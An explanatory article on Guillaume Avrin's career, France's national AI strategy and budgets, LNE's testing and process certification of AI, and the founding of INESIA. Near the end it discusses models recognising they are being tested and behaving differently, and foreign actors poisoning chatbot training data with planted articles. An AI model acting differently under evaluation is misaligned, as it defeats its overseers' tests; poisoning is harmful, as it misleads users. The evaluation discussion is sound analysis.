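# Guillaume Avrin and INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security

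## Avrin's career and the work of the national AI coordinator

Guillaume Avrin is a French engineer who specialises in testing artificial intelligence. He ran AI evaluation at the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's public laboratory for measurement, testing and certification, and coordinated the French state's AI strategy from January 2023 to June 2025. During his last months as coordinator, the state launched INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, which joins LNE with three other public bodies. INESIA took up the kind of work Avrin had done at LNE, measuring how AI systems perform so that people can judge whether to trust them, though he never headed the institute.

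Avrin trained at CentraleSupélec and Arts et Métiers, two selective French engineering schools, and holds a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience. When the French government (2023) announced his appointment as coordinator, it described him as the first French expert qualified in AI by Cofrac, the national accreditation body. According to an OECD profile from his LNE years, *Guillaume Avrin*, he designed test protocols, metrics and test environments for intelligent systems, and coordinated METRICS, a European consortium of 17 centres that test robots. He also led a group of about fifteen industrial companies that wrote a certification standard for AI, and headed the French delegation to the European committee that drafts AI standards.

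Avrin left government in June 2025, according to the trade publication ActuIA, and joined Arlequin AI, a Paris start-up founded in 2024, as Chief Go-to-Market & Public Sector Officer, responsible for business development, partnerships and public affairs. Arlequin's software analyses activity on the web and social networks for public and private decision-makers. *On ne confierait pas à un modèle de langage le pilotage* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that the company has since raised €28 million and is targeting security, defence and finance. The coordinator's post stayed vacant for about eight months. A 2026 parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale dates Avrin's departure to July 2025, a month later than ActuIA does, and his successor's arrival to March 2026.

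### The bodies around the coordinator

LNE specializes in metrology, the science of measurement, which includes how to calibrate an instrument and state the uncertainty of a reading. The laboratory tests products and certifies in writing that products or processes meet published requirements. Its AI evaluators apply the same practices to software and robots, using databases, simulators and physical test benches.

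The national AI coordinator works inside the Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's enterprise department. The DGE handles industrial policy, drafts measures to regulate digital markets, supports local business and helps companies adapt to digital and ecological change, with staff in Paris and the regions. Placing the coordinator there gives French AI policy an economic slant, and the DGE's other duties are a fair guide to what its director-general will want from a coordinator.

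The SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, prepares and coordinates government decisions on threats to the country. Nicolas Roche headed it in late 2026, when Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) appeared. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, is part of the SGDSN and protects state networks and critical operators from attack. The SGDSN and the DGE steer INESIA together.

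INESIA's two remaining members are Inria, the national research institute for digital science, and PEReN, a small state centre whose technical specialists help digital platform regulators.

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain set up the first in 2023. Several governments followed, and some have since replaced "safety" in the name with "security" or "standards". France counts INESIA among these institutes. In its February 2025 press kit, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA*, the government called INESIA a first in Europe, which is true only if "Europe" means the European Union, since Britain's institute came earlier.

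### How the coordinator's job works

President Emmanuel Macron announced the national AI strategy in March 2018, after a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. The secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior minister, named Bertrand Pailhès as the first coordinator, according to Télécom Paris' *Mounir Mahjoubi nomme Bertrand Pailhès* (2018). Pailhès worked in the prime minister's digital directorate. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe then chose Renaud Vedel, a senior official from the interior ministry, and placed him in the DGE, according to the Premier ministre's *Nomination de M. Renaud VEDEL* (2020). The ministers for higher education and for digital affairs announced Avrin's appointment together with the head of the general secretariat for investment. That secretariat runs France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan, on the prime minister's behalf. Avrin reported to the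 director-general of the DGE.

*La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a report by France's supreme audit institution, the Cour des comptes (2025), gives the fullest account of the coordinator's powers. Avrin chaired two monthly committees. One, the strategic committee, worked out the administrations' positions on each project. The project then went to another monthly committee, which oversees all digital spending under France 2030. If that committee approved, the secretariat for investment signed the formal decision. Projects above €15 million also needed the consent of the France 2030 executive committee, where the heads of the central ministry departments sit, and then of the prime minister. That last stage took several months.

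Once the money was available, an operator ran the scheme. The national research agency submits bids to an international jury, while Bpifrance, the public investment bank, follows a similar process without outside experts. The largest items in the strategy were far above the €15 million threshold, so a coordinator could shape a proposal and help it advance but could release very little money on their own.

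Avrin had a very small team, essentially one deputy, according to the Cour des comptes. The Direction générale des entreprises (DGE) job notice for that deputy, *Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), lists four missions for the coordinator: investing €1.5 billion, keeping the ministries' AI projects consistent, bringing public and private players together, and representing France in bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. The deputy was to be secretary to both committees, track contracts and budgets, answer parliament and the auditors, and help with training policy, computing, chips and foreign partnerships. The DGE warned applicants that the post might change or disappear within six months because the government was rethinking how to run the strategy.

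In the first phase, the strategy's steering committee brought together nine ministries, the secretariat for investment, the state's digital directorate, Inria and the national health data platform. The second phase added ANSSI and the coordinators of neighbouring strategies for electronics, cloud computing and digital health. Inria coordinated the research part of the strategy from 2019, and higher education as well from 2024. The armed forces ministry managed its own share of the first phase, about €366 million, and did not really integrate it into the strategy.

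A minister with AI in the title has ranked above the coordinator since September 2024. The post was first under the higher education ministry and moved to the economy ministry that December. Anne Le Hénanff held it in November 2026, when she answered senators' questions on the strategy (Molierac, 2026, *Souveraineté et emplois*).

### What the budget figures count

Published figures for the strategy differ by a factor of two, mostly because they cover different things. Avrin's figures come from his review of the strategy, which he wrote in December 2024 and ActuIA published in May 2025.

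| Phase | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2018–2022 | €1.5 billion | State money planned at the outset (€1,527 million) | French government, Cour des comptes |
| First | €1.3 billion | State money finally committed (about €1,272 million) | Cour des comptes |
| First | €1.85 billion | A total with no breakdown | Avrin in ActuIA |
| Second, from 2021–2023 | €2.1 or €2.2 billion | The package announced in November 2021, including €1.5 billion from the state | Cour des comptes, French government |
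| Second | €1.1 or €1 billion | France 2030 money programmed in the end (€1,055 million) | Cour des comptes, Avrin in ActuIA |

The Cour's €1.3 billion, though itself an approximation, is a better guide to what the state put in than Avrin's €1.85 billion. The auditors found that the official total for the first phase had changed from one political announcement to the next, and that nobody had kept a rigorous account. The largest discrepancies came from how much of the state's general-purpose funding was counted as AI spending. Figures for private contributions also lacked a reliable method. Avrin's figure may include some general-purpose funding and some private contributions, but he does not specify this in his review.

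In 2021, the state's share of funding for the second phase was announced as €1.5 billion. That figure still appeared in the DGE's job notice of April 2025, parts of which were old enough to refer to a December 2023 summit as upcoming. ActuIA likewise credited Avrin with mobilising more than €1.5 billion of public investment. By then the programmed sum had fallen by about a third, to €1,055 million. Of that, the state had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million (27%) by 30 June 2025.

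### Avrin's review and the auditors' report

Avrin defends his own record in his review, but he is frank about where he started. The plan he inherited, from 2021, focused on three technical fields: embedded AI, which runs inside devices; frugal AI, which needs little energy or data; and trustworthy AI. The state had therefore made trustworthy AI a priority before it hired Avrin, a specialist in testing. The plan did not include generative AI. Avrin recalls that when ChatGPT took off, LightOn was the only French company working on generative foundation models, and France's technological dependency was "almost complete". He spent the first half of 2023 moving money within the strategy to create a new line for generative AI.

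The auditors confirm the shift and show where some of the money came from. IA Clusters, the flagship programme for university AI centres, shrank from €450 million over seven years to €360 million over five, and the state stopped some schemes that it judged unconvincing. General cuts to France 2030 also put pressure on the budget that year. The new budget line for generative AI came to €136 million.

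By the end of 2024 Avrin could list more than a dozen French companies in the field, including Mistral for text, Kyutai for voice and Photoroom for images. The Cour des comptes also counts about ten new players and says that the mobilisation produced results. It is harder to tell how much of this the state caused. Avrin puts the funds raised in 2023 at €3.2 billion, more than twenty times the whole generative AI budget line, so most of the financing was private.

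Public money probably mattered more for computing. Avrin says that Jean Zay, the public supercomputer near Paris that researchers can use at little or no cost, was enlarged and given more engineers to help its users. A much larger machine was to follow as part of a European programme. He also reports that private investors promised €7 billion in 2024 to install AI chips in France. On data, he points to a European alliance of 19 countries that pools language resources, and to work on turning national archives into training material.

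His boldest claims are about trustworthy AI. He writes that France had won in all five European tenders for AI testing facilities and was the only EU member state in the international network of AI safety institutes, "and thus" had such an institute. That last claim was premature in December 2024, since INESIA opened only on 31 January 2025. But the Cour des comptes also found real progress on trust and frugality, though it found the results on embedded AI mixed. The three fields shared a budget line of €221 million, from which INESIA was funded.

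Avrin and the auditors both describe the phase's main purpose as spreading AI through the economy. Yet support for companies adopting AI received €10 million, about 1% of the budget, compared with €688 million for research and higher education. The Cour found that the hoped-for mass adoption had not happened. Schools, universities, vocational training and the civil service were also behind. About a third of Villani's 2018 recommendations still awaited action.

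The auditors were more positive about research. They credited the strategy with strengthening a network of research centres and noted that the number of AI start-ups had doubled since 2021, to more than 1,000. They also cited France's rise from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index, which they dated to between September 2024 and September 2025. Avrin had already reported the same rise for 2023 to 2024 in his review, so the auditors' dates look a year late.

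The Cour's main criticism of the steering is that the state launched the second phase without an overall evaluation of the first. That decision was made in November 2021, more than a year before Avrin arrived, but the state did the same with the third phase, announced in February 2025 while he was in office. Officials had let the first phase's indicators lapse and did not introduce the four replacements until 2024. These were updated once a year and used mainly for publicity. Day to day, the coordinator relied on senior experts, on the expectation that indicators would soon be out of date. This is surprising for an office run by a measurement specialist, but the concern had some basis, since a national research programme designed in 2021 had missed generative AI despite consulting scientists widely.

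The Cour des comptes calls the strategy's governance complex, while Avrin describes it as streamlined. The slow spending supports the auditors' view. IA Clusters, announced in November 2021, received its first funding commitments only at the end of 2024. Each large project required so many signatures that a more forceful coordinator with the same powers could hardly have moved much faster.

The Cour proposed abolishing the post in its present form and asked the government to create, by the end of 2025, a secretariat-general for AI under the prime minister, with authority over the agencies involved, a budget covering all ministries and a proper team. Instead, the government filled the coordinator's post again in March 2026. In June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised more money, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). Business adoption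 was still slow. A plan launched in July 2025, just after Avrin left, aimed to give 1,000 companies a diagnosis of how they could use AI, and Ducellier (2026) found in *« Osez l'IA »* that 70 had begun.

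## How LNE tests AI systems and certifies their developers

In a 2021 interview with ActuIA, Avrin, then head of AI evaluation at LNE, argued that many AI systems can be evaluated only by experiment. These systems are black boxes, either because the developer keeps their inner workings closed or because they are too complicated for a person to understand. An engineer therefore cannot explain their decisions or prove formally that they will do their job. Instead, the evaluator gives the system chosen inputs, compares its outputs with the right answers and trusts it as far as the results allow.

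Avrin did not think that being a black box made AI unusual. LNE measures the hardness of a material when it cannot calculate it from the chemical composition, and a driving examiner watches how a candidate drives without knowing how the candidate thinks. But a person can pass a driving test in thirty minutes, while an autonomous vehicle has to cover several thousand kilometres before approval. Avrin concluded that the size of the test, including which conditions to vary and how finely, is a greater difficulty than the black box.

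Designers define a conventional machine's job completely in advance, so a tester can check the machine against its specification. AI systems are useful largely because they adapt to varied conditions, and an error rate means little unless the tester also describes the test conditions. Avrin therefore wanted evaluators to measure the conditions of use as well as the errors, and to give more weight to robustness than to performance under favorable conditions.

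This is a good argument for testing AI systems, but it does not show that testing will be enough. Avrin acknowledged that the systems LNE tested coped badly with changes in the weather, rare events, faulty sensors and deliberate attacks. He also said that evaluators could hardly assess objectively whether a system's decisions were ethical or explainable, because they had no agreed reference to measure against.

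### A test from start to finish

LNE has evaluated AI since 2008. Its evaluators begin by defining the task, the conditions in which people will use the system and those in which they should not. They then list the influencing factors, which are conditions such as light, weather and temperature that affect how well the system performs. *Review of Challenge Initiatives* (Avrin, 2020) describes a process in which evaluators record these decisions and the metrics in a written evaluation plan before they collect any outputs.

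Evaluators then build the test data. They calculate coverage, the share of the intended conditions that the data represent. They can fill gaps by adding rain, snow or sensor noise to existing images, rotating the images, or using another AI model to generate difficult cases. They also check that the sensors that recorded the data match those on the deployed system.

Test data must stay separate from training data, since a system can score well on examples it was trained on without having learned the task. Stéphane Jourdain, who headed LNE's medical environment testing division, told DirectIndustry in *France's Plans for AI Evaluation* that LNE usually acquires new data because a client's own data may be biased, sometimes on purpose. Avrin said rare diseases can be an exception, because the developer may hold almost all the existing data. The evaluator then has to use records that the developer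 left out of training, and can alter them to make memorised answers less useful.

Human annotators supply the right answers, for example by outlining every pedestrian in a photograph. They make mistakes, so evaluators check a sample of their work, take majority votes, and measure how often annotators agree with one another and with their own earlier answers.

Then the evaluators run the system, which LNE can do entirely as a black-box test, judging outputs without access to the code. Developers who reveal the intermediate steps get a more precise diagnosis, according to Jourdain, but LNE will not tell them how to fix the fault, to stay impartial. The evaluators score the outputs against the annotators' answers. To test robustness, they disturb the inputs and check how the score changes.

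LNE's clients choose which tests to pay for. Most want to know whether their product works well, Jourdain said, and without a legal obligation LNE could not insist on testing whether it was safe.

### How much a clean result proves

The size of a test matters because the number of possible scenarios grows quickly with the number of factors that affect performance. A hypothetical delivery robot's performance might depend on five factors: light, rain, temperature, road surface and crowding. If each factor has four levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 scenarios. With ten such factors, there are more than a million.

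Now suppose the robot completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, and that the trials represent the conditions it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. At 1,000 deliveries a day, the robot could still fail three times a day on average. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

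Running each of the 1,024 scenarios once would not justify the 0.3% figure, because it would give a rare storm the same weight as an ordinary afternoon and would provide little evidence of how often the robot would fail in each scenario.

### Simulation, realism and LEIA

Testers turn to simulation because of numbers like these, and because some scenarios would end in a real accident. But every simulation simplifies the world, so Avrin considered a compromise between completeness and realism unavoidable. The original meaning of "benchmark" involves a similar compromise. According to *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023), the word first referred to fixing a rifle to a bench so that testers could compare the spread of its shots without depending on a marksman. This made the results repeatable but left out the effect of the person who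 would actually fire the rifle.

LEIA, LNE's laboratory for evaluating AI, has three platforms that offer different compromises. LNE announced government funding for it in February 2021. Avrin described it as a network that would eventually bring together France's research laboratories, test centres and data owners.

| Platform | What LNE tests | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEIA Simulation | The algorithm alone, in a simulated world | Several million variations of the environment | Leaves out the robot's real processing time and control loop |
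| LEIA Immersion | A real robot in front of a 300° screen | Includes the robot's own computing power and battery | The surroundings are still a projection |
| LEIA Action | A real robot on physical obstacles | Real movement, in controlled temperature and light | Covers few scenarios |

On the Immersion platform, cameras track the robot and feed its movements to a digital copy inside the simulator, which updates the projected scene. LNE can therefore switch the test setting from a hospital to a vineyard without building either. The Action platform has a climatic chamber and physical modules such as rough ground, mazes, handles and valves. Its weakness is that results may not carry over if the real setting differs from the test, as could happen with the stairs in Jourdain's example of a robot for a nursing home.

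It makes sense to use the platforms in sequence, first simulation to find the conditions that cause problems, then physical tests to check whether they are real. Other robot testers also work in stages. The teams in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) spent a year developing metrics for library and cleaning robots, then applied them in the laboratory and finally in practical conditions.

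LNE based the Action modules for movement and handling on those of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Using the same obstacles should make it easier to compare robots tested in different countries. In 2021 Avrin called LNE's relationship with NIST a strategic partnership specific to AI. He also reviewed the two bodies' evaluation campaigns with Elena Messina and Swen Ribeiro in a chapter of the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*.

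### METRICS and the weeding robots

METRICS, the consortium that Avrin coordinated, applied these methods to robot competitions. Its partners ran contests in healthcare, farming, industrial inspection and manufacturing. They repeated each contest over several years, starting with a trial run to find faults in the test itself.

The farming contest, ACRE, grew out of ROSE, an earlier competition for weeding robots that the French government launched to help reduce pesticide use. Regnier, Avrin and colleagues describe the protocol in detail in *Validation de méthodologies d'évaluation de solutions de désherbage autonomes* (2021). The organisers sowed maize and beans in a field at Montoldre, in central France, and added four species of weed. They then tested how well the robots could detect plants, destroy weeds, and finally do the whole weeding job.

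For the detection test, every robot photographed the same rows within a short time, in random order, and its software outlined each plant and labelled it as crop or weed. The organisers drew 250 images at random for human annotators to mark up, and had two people annotate 10% of the images as a check. They then matched the robot's outlines with the annotators' and calculated an error rate:

error rate = (confusions + false detections + missed plants) ÷ plants marked by the annotators

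A false detection or a missed plant counts as one error, and a confusion between crop and weed counts as two. For example, if the annotators marked 200 plants and a robot missed 10, falsely detected 6 and confused crop and weed for 5, its error rate would be (10 + 6 + 10) ÷ 200, or 13%. The formula penalises mistaking a crop for a weed and mistaking a weed for a crop equally, although a farmer would presumably rather keep a weed than lose a maize plant, but the organisers also reported separate results for crops and weeds.

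To test the weeding tools on their own, the organisers placed yellow discs around weeds and blue ones around crops, so that they could measure how well a tool worked even if the robot's vision was poor. They removed the discs when testing the whole job. People counted the plants before and after each robot passed. Barbosa, who presented the challenge for LNE, said this could mean counting up to 4,700 stems of ryegrass. Two people counted independently, and a third stepped in if their totals differed by more than 10%.

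That tolerance limits how precisely the test can rank robots. If a robot leaves a fifth of the weeds, a 10% error in counting those weeds changes its success rate by two percentage points. A smaller difference between two robots may be due to counting error.

The organisers could control some influencing factors, such as how densely they sowed the weeds, but could only measure others, including wind, sunlight and soil moisture. In 2020 the pandemic forced them to move the trial from late spring to October, and Regnier and colleagues acknowledge that the different weather made the results harder to interpret. Recording the weather did not solve this problem, which is the one Avrin had in mind.

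ACRE added a navigation test and a second site with different soil at Cornaredo, near Milan. It held its first official contest at Montoldre in June 2022, according to Politecnico di Milano's *Robots in the Field for a More Sustainable Agriculture* (2022). Ten teams took part in that campaign and eleven in the next. According to *Field campaign and experimental design for robot performance evaluation (ACRE 2023)* (Luglio, Sportelli and colleagues, 2023), the key challenges in navigation are estimating the vehicle's heading and adapting its steering.

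Teams without a robot could enter a contest based on images. In 2023 ACRE gave them 700 labelled images for training and 100 for development, then 200 new ones for the final test. Each team had a week and three submissions, so it had little chance to tune its model to the test by trial and error.

METRICS as a whole attracted more than 100 teams and tested more than 50 robots, according to its final summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. The summary gives no error rates, which is odd for a project devoted to measurement. The project's lasting products are its evaluation plans and shared datasets, which other testers can reuse. These are good evidence that LNE and its partners can design a careful test, but a farmer couldn't use them to decide which robot to buy.

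### Certifying the developer

LNE also certifies how companies build AI. In 2020, it set up a working group, which Avrin coordinated, to write a standard. ActuIA counted 13 members, including Orange, Thales, Schneider Electric, Capgemini and Axionable, a small AI consultancy. LNE accepted public comments on a draft until 21 May 2021 and introduced the certification later that year. The certification is voluntary and applies to machine learning systems in any industry.

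The standard covers four processes. In design, the developer turns a customer's need into specifications. Development turns these into a version ready for evaluation, and evaluation checks that version before release. Maintenance keeps the system within its specifications while people use it.

*AI Processes Certification* (Delaborde, 2023) summarises the requirements. Developers must agree acceptance criteria with the customer, check that their data are representative, keep test data independent of training data, and assign development and evaluation to different people. They must also identify the factors that influence performance and test in real operating conditions. These requirements include much of Avrin's approach to testing.

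The standard sets objectives and lets developers choose the technical solution, which they have to document and justify. Avrin said the working group chose this approach to avoid slowing innovation. It also helps keep the standard current, since a list of approved techniques from 2021 would be dated by now. But more depends on the auditor, who has to decide whether a developer's justification is good enough. Companies that might seek certification also helped write the rules, and they had an interest in keeping them flexible.

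Auditors first study the developer's documents. They then visit, record any failures to meet the requirements and write a report. A committee reviews the developer's corrections and decides whether to grant the certificate. LNE returns after 12 and 24 months, and the developer must renew the certificate after three years.

Axionable was the first company to obtain the certificate, ActuIA reported. It had also sat on the working group, so its success is weak evidence of how an outsider would do. The testimonials in LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* come from Axionable, from the research centre of the road-building company Colas, and from the data laboratory of the bank Crédit Agricole.

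A customer could easily mistake this certificate for an assessment of the product. Jourdain said the certificate does not mean that the AI is effective, safe or ethical, and called it "a starting point but far from sufficient". LNE is less careful in its marketing. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* describes the process certificate as "reliably demonstrating the levels of performance, robustness, ethics and explainability" that AI solutions achieve. The Colas testimonial also refers to certifying its "solution", Infracare. Jourdain is right, because an audit of working methods cannot show how often a particular system fails.

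Process certification still has advantages. Product tests are expensive, differ between industries and, as Jourdain noted in 2024, lack the standard methods that exist for physical goods. A process audit also covers what happens after release, when a system may change and an old test result may no longer apply. Delaborde compares the approach with the CE marking of medical devices, which also relies partly on control of the manufacturer's processes. The best evidence for a buyer would be a certificate and a test of the product in the buyer's own conditions.

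LNE now sells its certificate alongside one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. That standard covers how the whole organisation manages risks, responsibilities and continuous improvement. LNE's own certificate covers the engineering in more detail, including datasets and metrics, and LNE recommends combining the two.

Both certificates can help a company prepare for the EU AI Act, which sets its heaviest requirements for high-risk systems. agrifoodTEF, an EU-backed test facility for farming, describes the process certificate as in line with the Act's technical documentation requirements in its listing *Certification of AI processes by LNE*. But neither certificate replaces the conformity assessment that the Act requires.

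### General-purpose models

Avrin's method works best when the evaluator can say what the system is for. A weeding robot, for example, works on a particular crop, in a particular field and season. A general-purpose language model may draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question, and its developer cannot list all its uses in advance. Coverage, the share of possible conditions that the test data represent, then loses its meaning because nobody knows the full set of conditions. The 0.3% limit fails for the same reason, since it holds only for trials that represent actual use.

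Avrin and his co-authors had already written in their OECD chapter that it seemed possible to compare AI with human intelligence only task by task or capability by capability. LNE largely follows that approach with generative AI, offering to test particular functions such as transcription and translation. These tests are useful to people who need those functions, but they give much less assurance about how the same model will perform on other tasks.

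A more serious problem is that a system may detect that it is being tested. Some recent models produce statements that they may be undergoing a test. A black-box test is informative only if the system behaves the same way after the test. The driving test, Avrin's own comparison, has the same weakness, since candidates know that the examiner is watching and may drive differently the next day.

The best reply from measurement science is to claim less from test results. *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) argues that a benchmark is an instrument, and that researchers should report its readings with its precision and the smallest difference it can detect. A metre stick, for example, can't show which of two sheets of paper is thicker. Metrologists also accept that they can never know the true value of a quantity, so they state their procedure and their uncertainty.

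On this view, an evaluator can report an error rate, with its uncertainty, for a defined set of tasks without having a complete list of the model's uses or making any claim about other tasks. A hospital that wants to use the model for discharge letters can then test it on discharge letters, where the hospital can list the conditions that matter. Avrin's argument still holds for particular applications, but this approach doesn't provide a general verdict about the model.

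The reply is weaker against the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Evaluators could treat the signs of a test as another influencing factor, making some trials look artificial and others look like ordinary use, and compare the model's behaviour. A difference would reveal the problem and give some idea of its size. But if the model recognised every trial as a test, they would find no difference, and more trials of the same kind would not help. They would need evidence from the model's everyday use, or from the inner workings that Avrin had assumed they could not read.

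## How INESIA was created, how it works and how it compares with the British and American institutes

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, France, the European Union and several other countries adopted a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The declaration supported efforts to create AI safety institutes but did not require signatories to found one. France announced INESIA eight months later and presented it as a step in line with the declaration, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025).

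Inria, LNE, PEReN and ANSSI were working together on evaluation before the Seoul declaration. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), an interview from the days around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Fabien Le Voyer, the director of Inria's AI programme, said that Inria had been working with the other three for more than a year, which puts the start in early 2024 at the latest. Inria already had separate agreements with each of them. The declaration gave the government a diplomatic reason to name an arrangement that was already taking shape.

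Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, six days before the summit week began. Indiplomacy quotes her as saying the institute would help people understand AI models and so use them with confidence. The economy ministry wanted AI to transform the economy, and argued that this required tools to guarantee the technology's security in sensitive sectors such as medicine, education, industry and information. Avrin had been making much the same argument since his years at LNE.

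### Avrin's part

Avrin was national AI coordinator throughout this period. He worked inside one of INESIA's two steering departments, and the strategy he coordinated funded the institute, so INESIA probably could not have been created without his office. Le Voyer also named that office, the "national AI coordination", as a partner in a planned ranking of language models in French.

How much Avrin shaped INESIA's creation is unknown. LNE, Inria and Campus France described the launch without mentioning him or explaining who chose a federation over a new agency, or who negotiated the division of authority between the DGE and the SGDSN. It is also unclear whether Avrin pressed for the inclusion of LNE, his former employer. LNE had a strong case without his help, since by its own count it had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in language processing, image processing and robotics.

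In his December 2024 review, which ActuIA later published, Avrin prematurely claimed that France already had an AI safety institute. He inferred this from the country's membership of the international network of such institutes. The claim is the clearest evidence of his thinking about INESIA.

The inference does not hold, because members of the network did not need a dedicated institute. The European Commission also belongs through its AI Office, which is mainly a regulator. LNE (2025) gave the opposite order, writing that France joined the network by creating INESIA. Campus France's version, in which INESIA would let France "play a full role" in the network, fits the dates best. France had joined supported by a group of cooperating laboratories, which it named later. Avrin would have known that the announcement was coming, and he was probably describing that group as if it had already been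 announced.

### Two steering departments and four members

INESIA has no legal personality, so the law does not recognise it as an entity separate from its members. It cannot employ anyone, sign contracts or own equipment. Its members do these things in their own names, and the people who work on INESIA's projects remain the members' employees.

Of the two departments that steer INESIA, the SGDSN is concerned with national security and the DGE with the health of French business. Neither has authority over the other, so a serious disagreement would presumably have to go to the prime minister's office.

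The two departments also have more control over some members than others. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, and PEReN is part of the economy ministry. Inria and LNE are public institutions with their own management and budgets, so the departments have to persuade or pay them.

Each member has expertise the others lack. ANSSI knows how attackers break into systems, LNE knows how to design a test and state its uncertainty, and Inria has the researchers. PEReN examines the algorithms of large digital platforms for regulators, and had already worked with Inria's RegalIA project. Since 2020, RegalIA has built software to detect how companies such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. That experience is useful for AI evaluation because it involves studying commercial systems from outside, usually without the company's help.

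LNE lists three missions for the institute: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Le Voyer gave most weight to regulation. He said that INESIA differed from other safety institutes because it worked within the EU AI Act and would cover every kind of system the Act regulates, including ones that are neither generative nor advanced. It would supply metrics, methods and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15, which set requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

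This makes INESIA's remit very broad, covering a hospital's diagnostic software and a recruiter's sorting tool as well as the most capable language models. The breadth suits LNE, whose methods work best on systems with a defined purpose. It also reflects the Act's division of supervision between the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities, which oversee most high-risk systems. A French institute that wants to help a French regulator will therefore spend much of its time on high-risk systems.

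However, LNE's position is awkward because it sells tests and certificates to companies that must comply with the Act, and now belongs to an institute that advises the regulator on how to check compliance. In announcing INESIA's launch, LNE directed readers to its services for meeting the Act's requirements. Separating the two activities within LNE would solve most of the problem, and test laboratories in other industries routinely do this.

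Relations between security officials and researchers could also cause trouble. Le Voyer wanted INESIA to involve the whole national scientific community. But the SGDSN also oversees France's restricted research zones, about 1,500 areas in laboratories and companies that nobody may enter without a background check. At a hearing in May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 71* (2026), the left-wing deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin complained that these zones were turning institutes such as Inria into "bunkers". Agnès Romatet-Espagne, a director at the SGDSN, replied that only 2% of the checks led to a refusal and that the SGDSN did not process all the requests itself. However, some researchers may never apply, and the refusal rate would not include them. Evaluating dangerous capabilities requires secrecy, but INESIA will need to decide which of its projects need it.

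### Money and staff

France 2030 funds INESIA through the strategy's budget line for embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI. LNE, Inria and Campus France gave neither a budget nor a headcount when they described the institute in early 2025. Either figure would be difficult to calculate, because an ANSSI engineer who spends two days a week testing a model for INESIA remains an ANSSI employee.

The members' overall budgets are a poor guide to INESIA's own resources. The Sénat puts the SGDSN's spending for 2026 at €318 million, €23 million more than the year before, but that sum covers ANSSI and several other services. In a longer report on the same budget, the Sénat calls 2026 a pivotal year for ANSSI, which has to carry out a national cybersecurity strategy and prepare for two European directives. These new duties need funding and compete with AI evaluation for the same specialists.

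### What INESIA has done

The first projects were joint and timed for the Paris summit. Le Voyer said that Inria, through INESIA, had contributed to a report on the cybersecurity risks of AI. He also announced the ranking of language models in French, which Inria would publish with LNE, GENCI (the public computing agency), Hugging Face (a company that hosts openly available models) and Avrin's office. One of its tests would use questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam.

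A French ranking is useful because most well-known tests are in English and a model can do noticeably worse in another language. The exam is a weaker choice. Past papers and sample answers have circulated online for years, so a language model has very likely trained on some of them, and new questions would be needed to follow LNE's own rule on keeping test and training data apart. A school could learn something about a model's French and general knowledge from a good score, but very little about its security.

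INESIA had a first roadmap by March 2026, when Nicolas Roche, the head of the SGDSN, appeared before the National Assembly's defence committee for a hearing on foreign information manipulation. In his opening statement, Roche listed the roadmap among the major strategies that the SGDSN had recently coordinated, alongside those for defence, space and cybersecurity (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 40*, 2026). He said the main task since the previous summer had been to put these strategies into practice. He did not mention INESIA again in the statement.

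Roche told the deputies that deepfakes, the fabricated images and videos that worry the public most, are not that hard to detect. He was more concerned that hostile actors would manipulate the AI models themselves, which helps to explain why a defence secretariat wants to test them. If a foreign state can influence what a popular chatbot tells French users about an election, for example by planting false articles where developers gather training data, investigators have no single fake to find. Someone has to question the model systematically and compare its answers over time. INESIA's members are better equipped for this evaluation work than a service that tracks networks of fake accounts.

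The institute published its first batch of work on 7 December 2026, Boursorama reported. The outlet described France as far behind the United States and China in building AI models and trying to gain influence through its expertise in security. That ambition is sensible, since testing a model costs far less than training one. But INESIA took 22 months to publish this first batch, and such influence depends on a steady supply of results that other governments find useful.

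### Inria's research programme and ANSSI's tender

In September 2026, Inria, one of INESIA's members, launched a research programme on AI evaluation with €13.5 million from France 2030. According to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), its purpose is to evaluate the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. Inria runs it as a "programme agency", a research body that the state asks to organise a field for the whole country.

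This is almost certainly the programme that Le Voyer promised in early 2025, when he said that one of INESIA's missions was to consolidate a research programme led by Inria within its programme agency. The subject, leader and framework are the same. If so, INESIA's scientific arm received its funding nearly 20 months after the launch. But Inria controls the programme, and INESIA's influence over it depends on how closely Inria chooses to work with the other members.

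Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, pointed out in the same interview that new models appear every month while research teams around the world study evaluation without much organisation. The common programme could help the institute considerably, because it can fund work that no client of LNE would pay for, such as research on how to test a model that may recognise that it is being tested.

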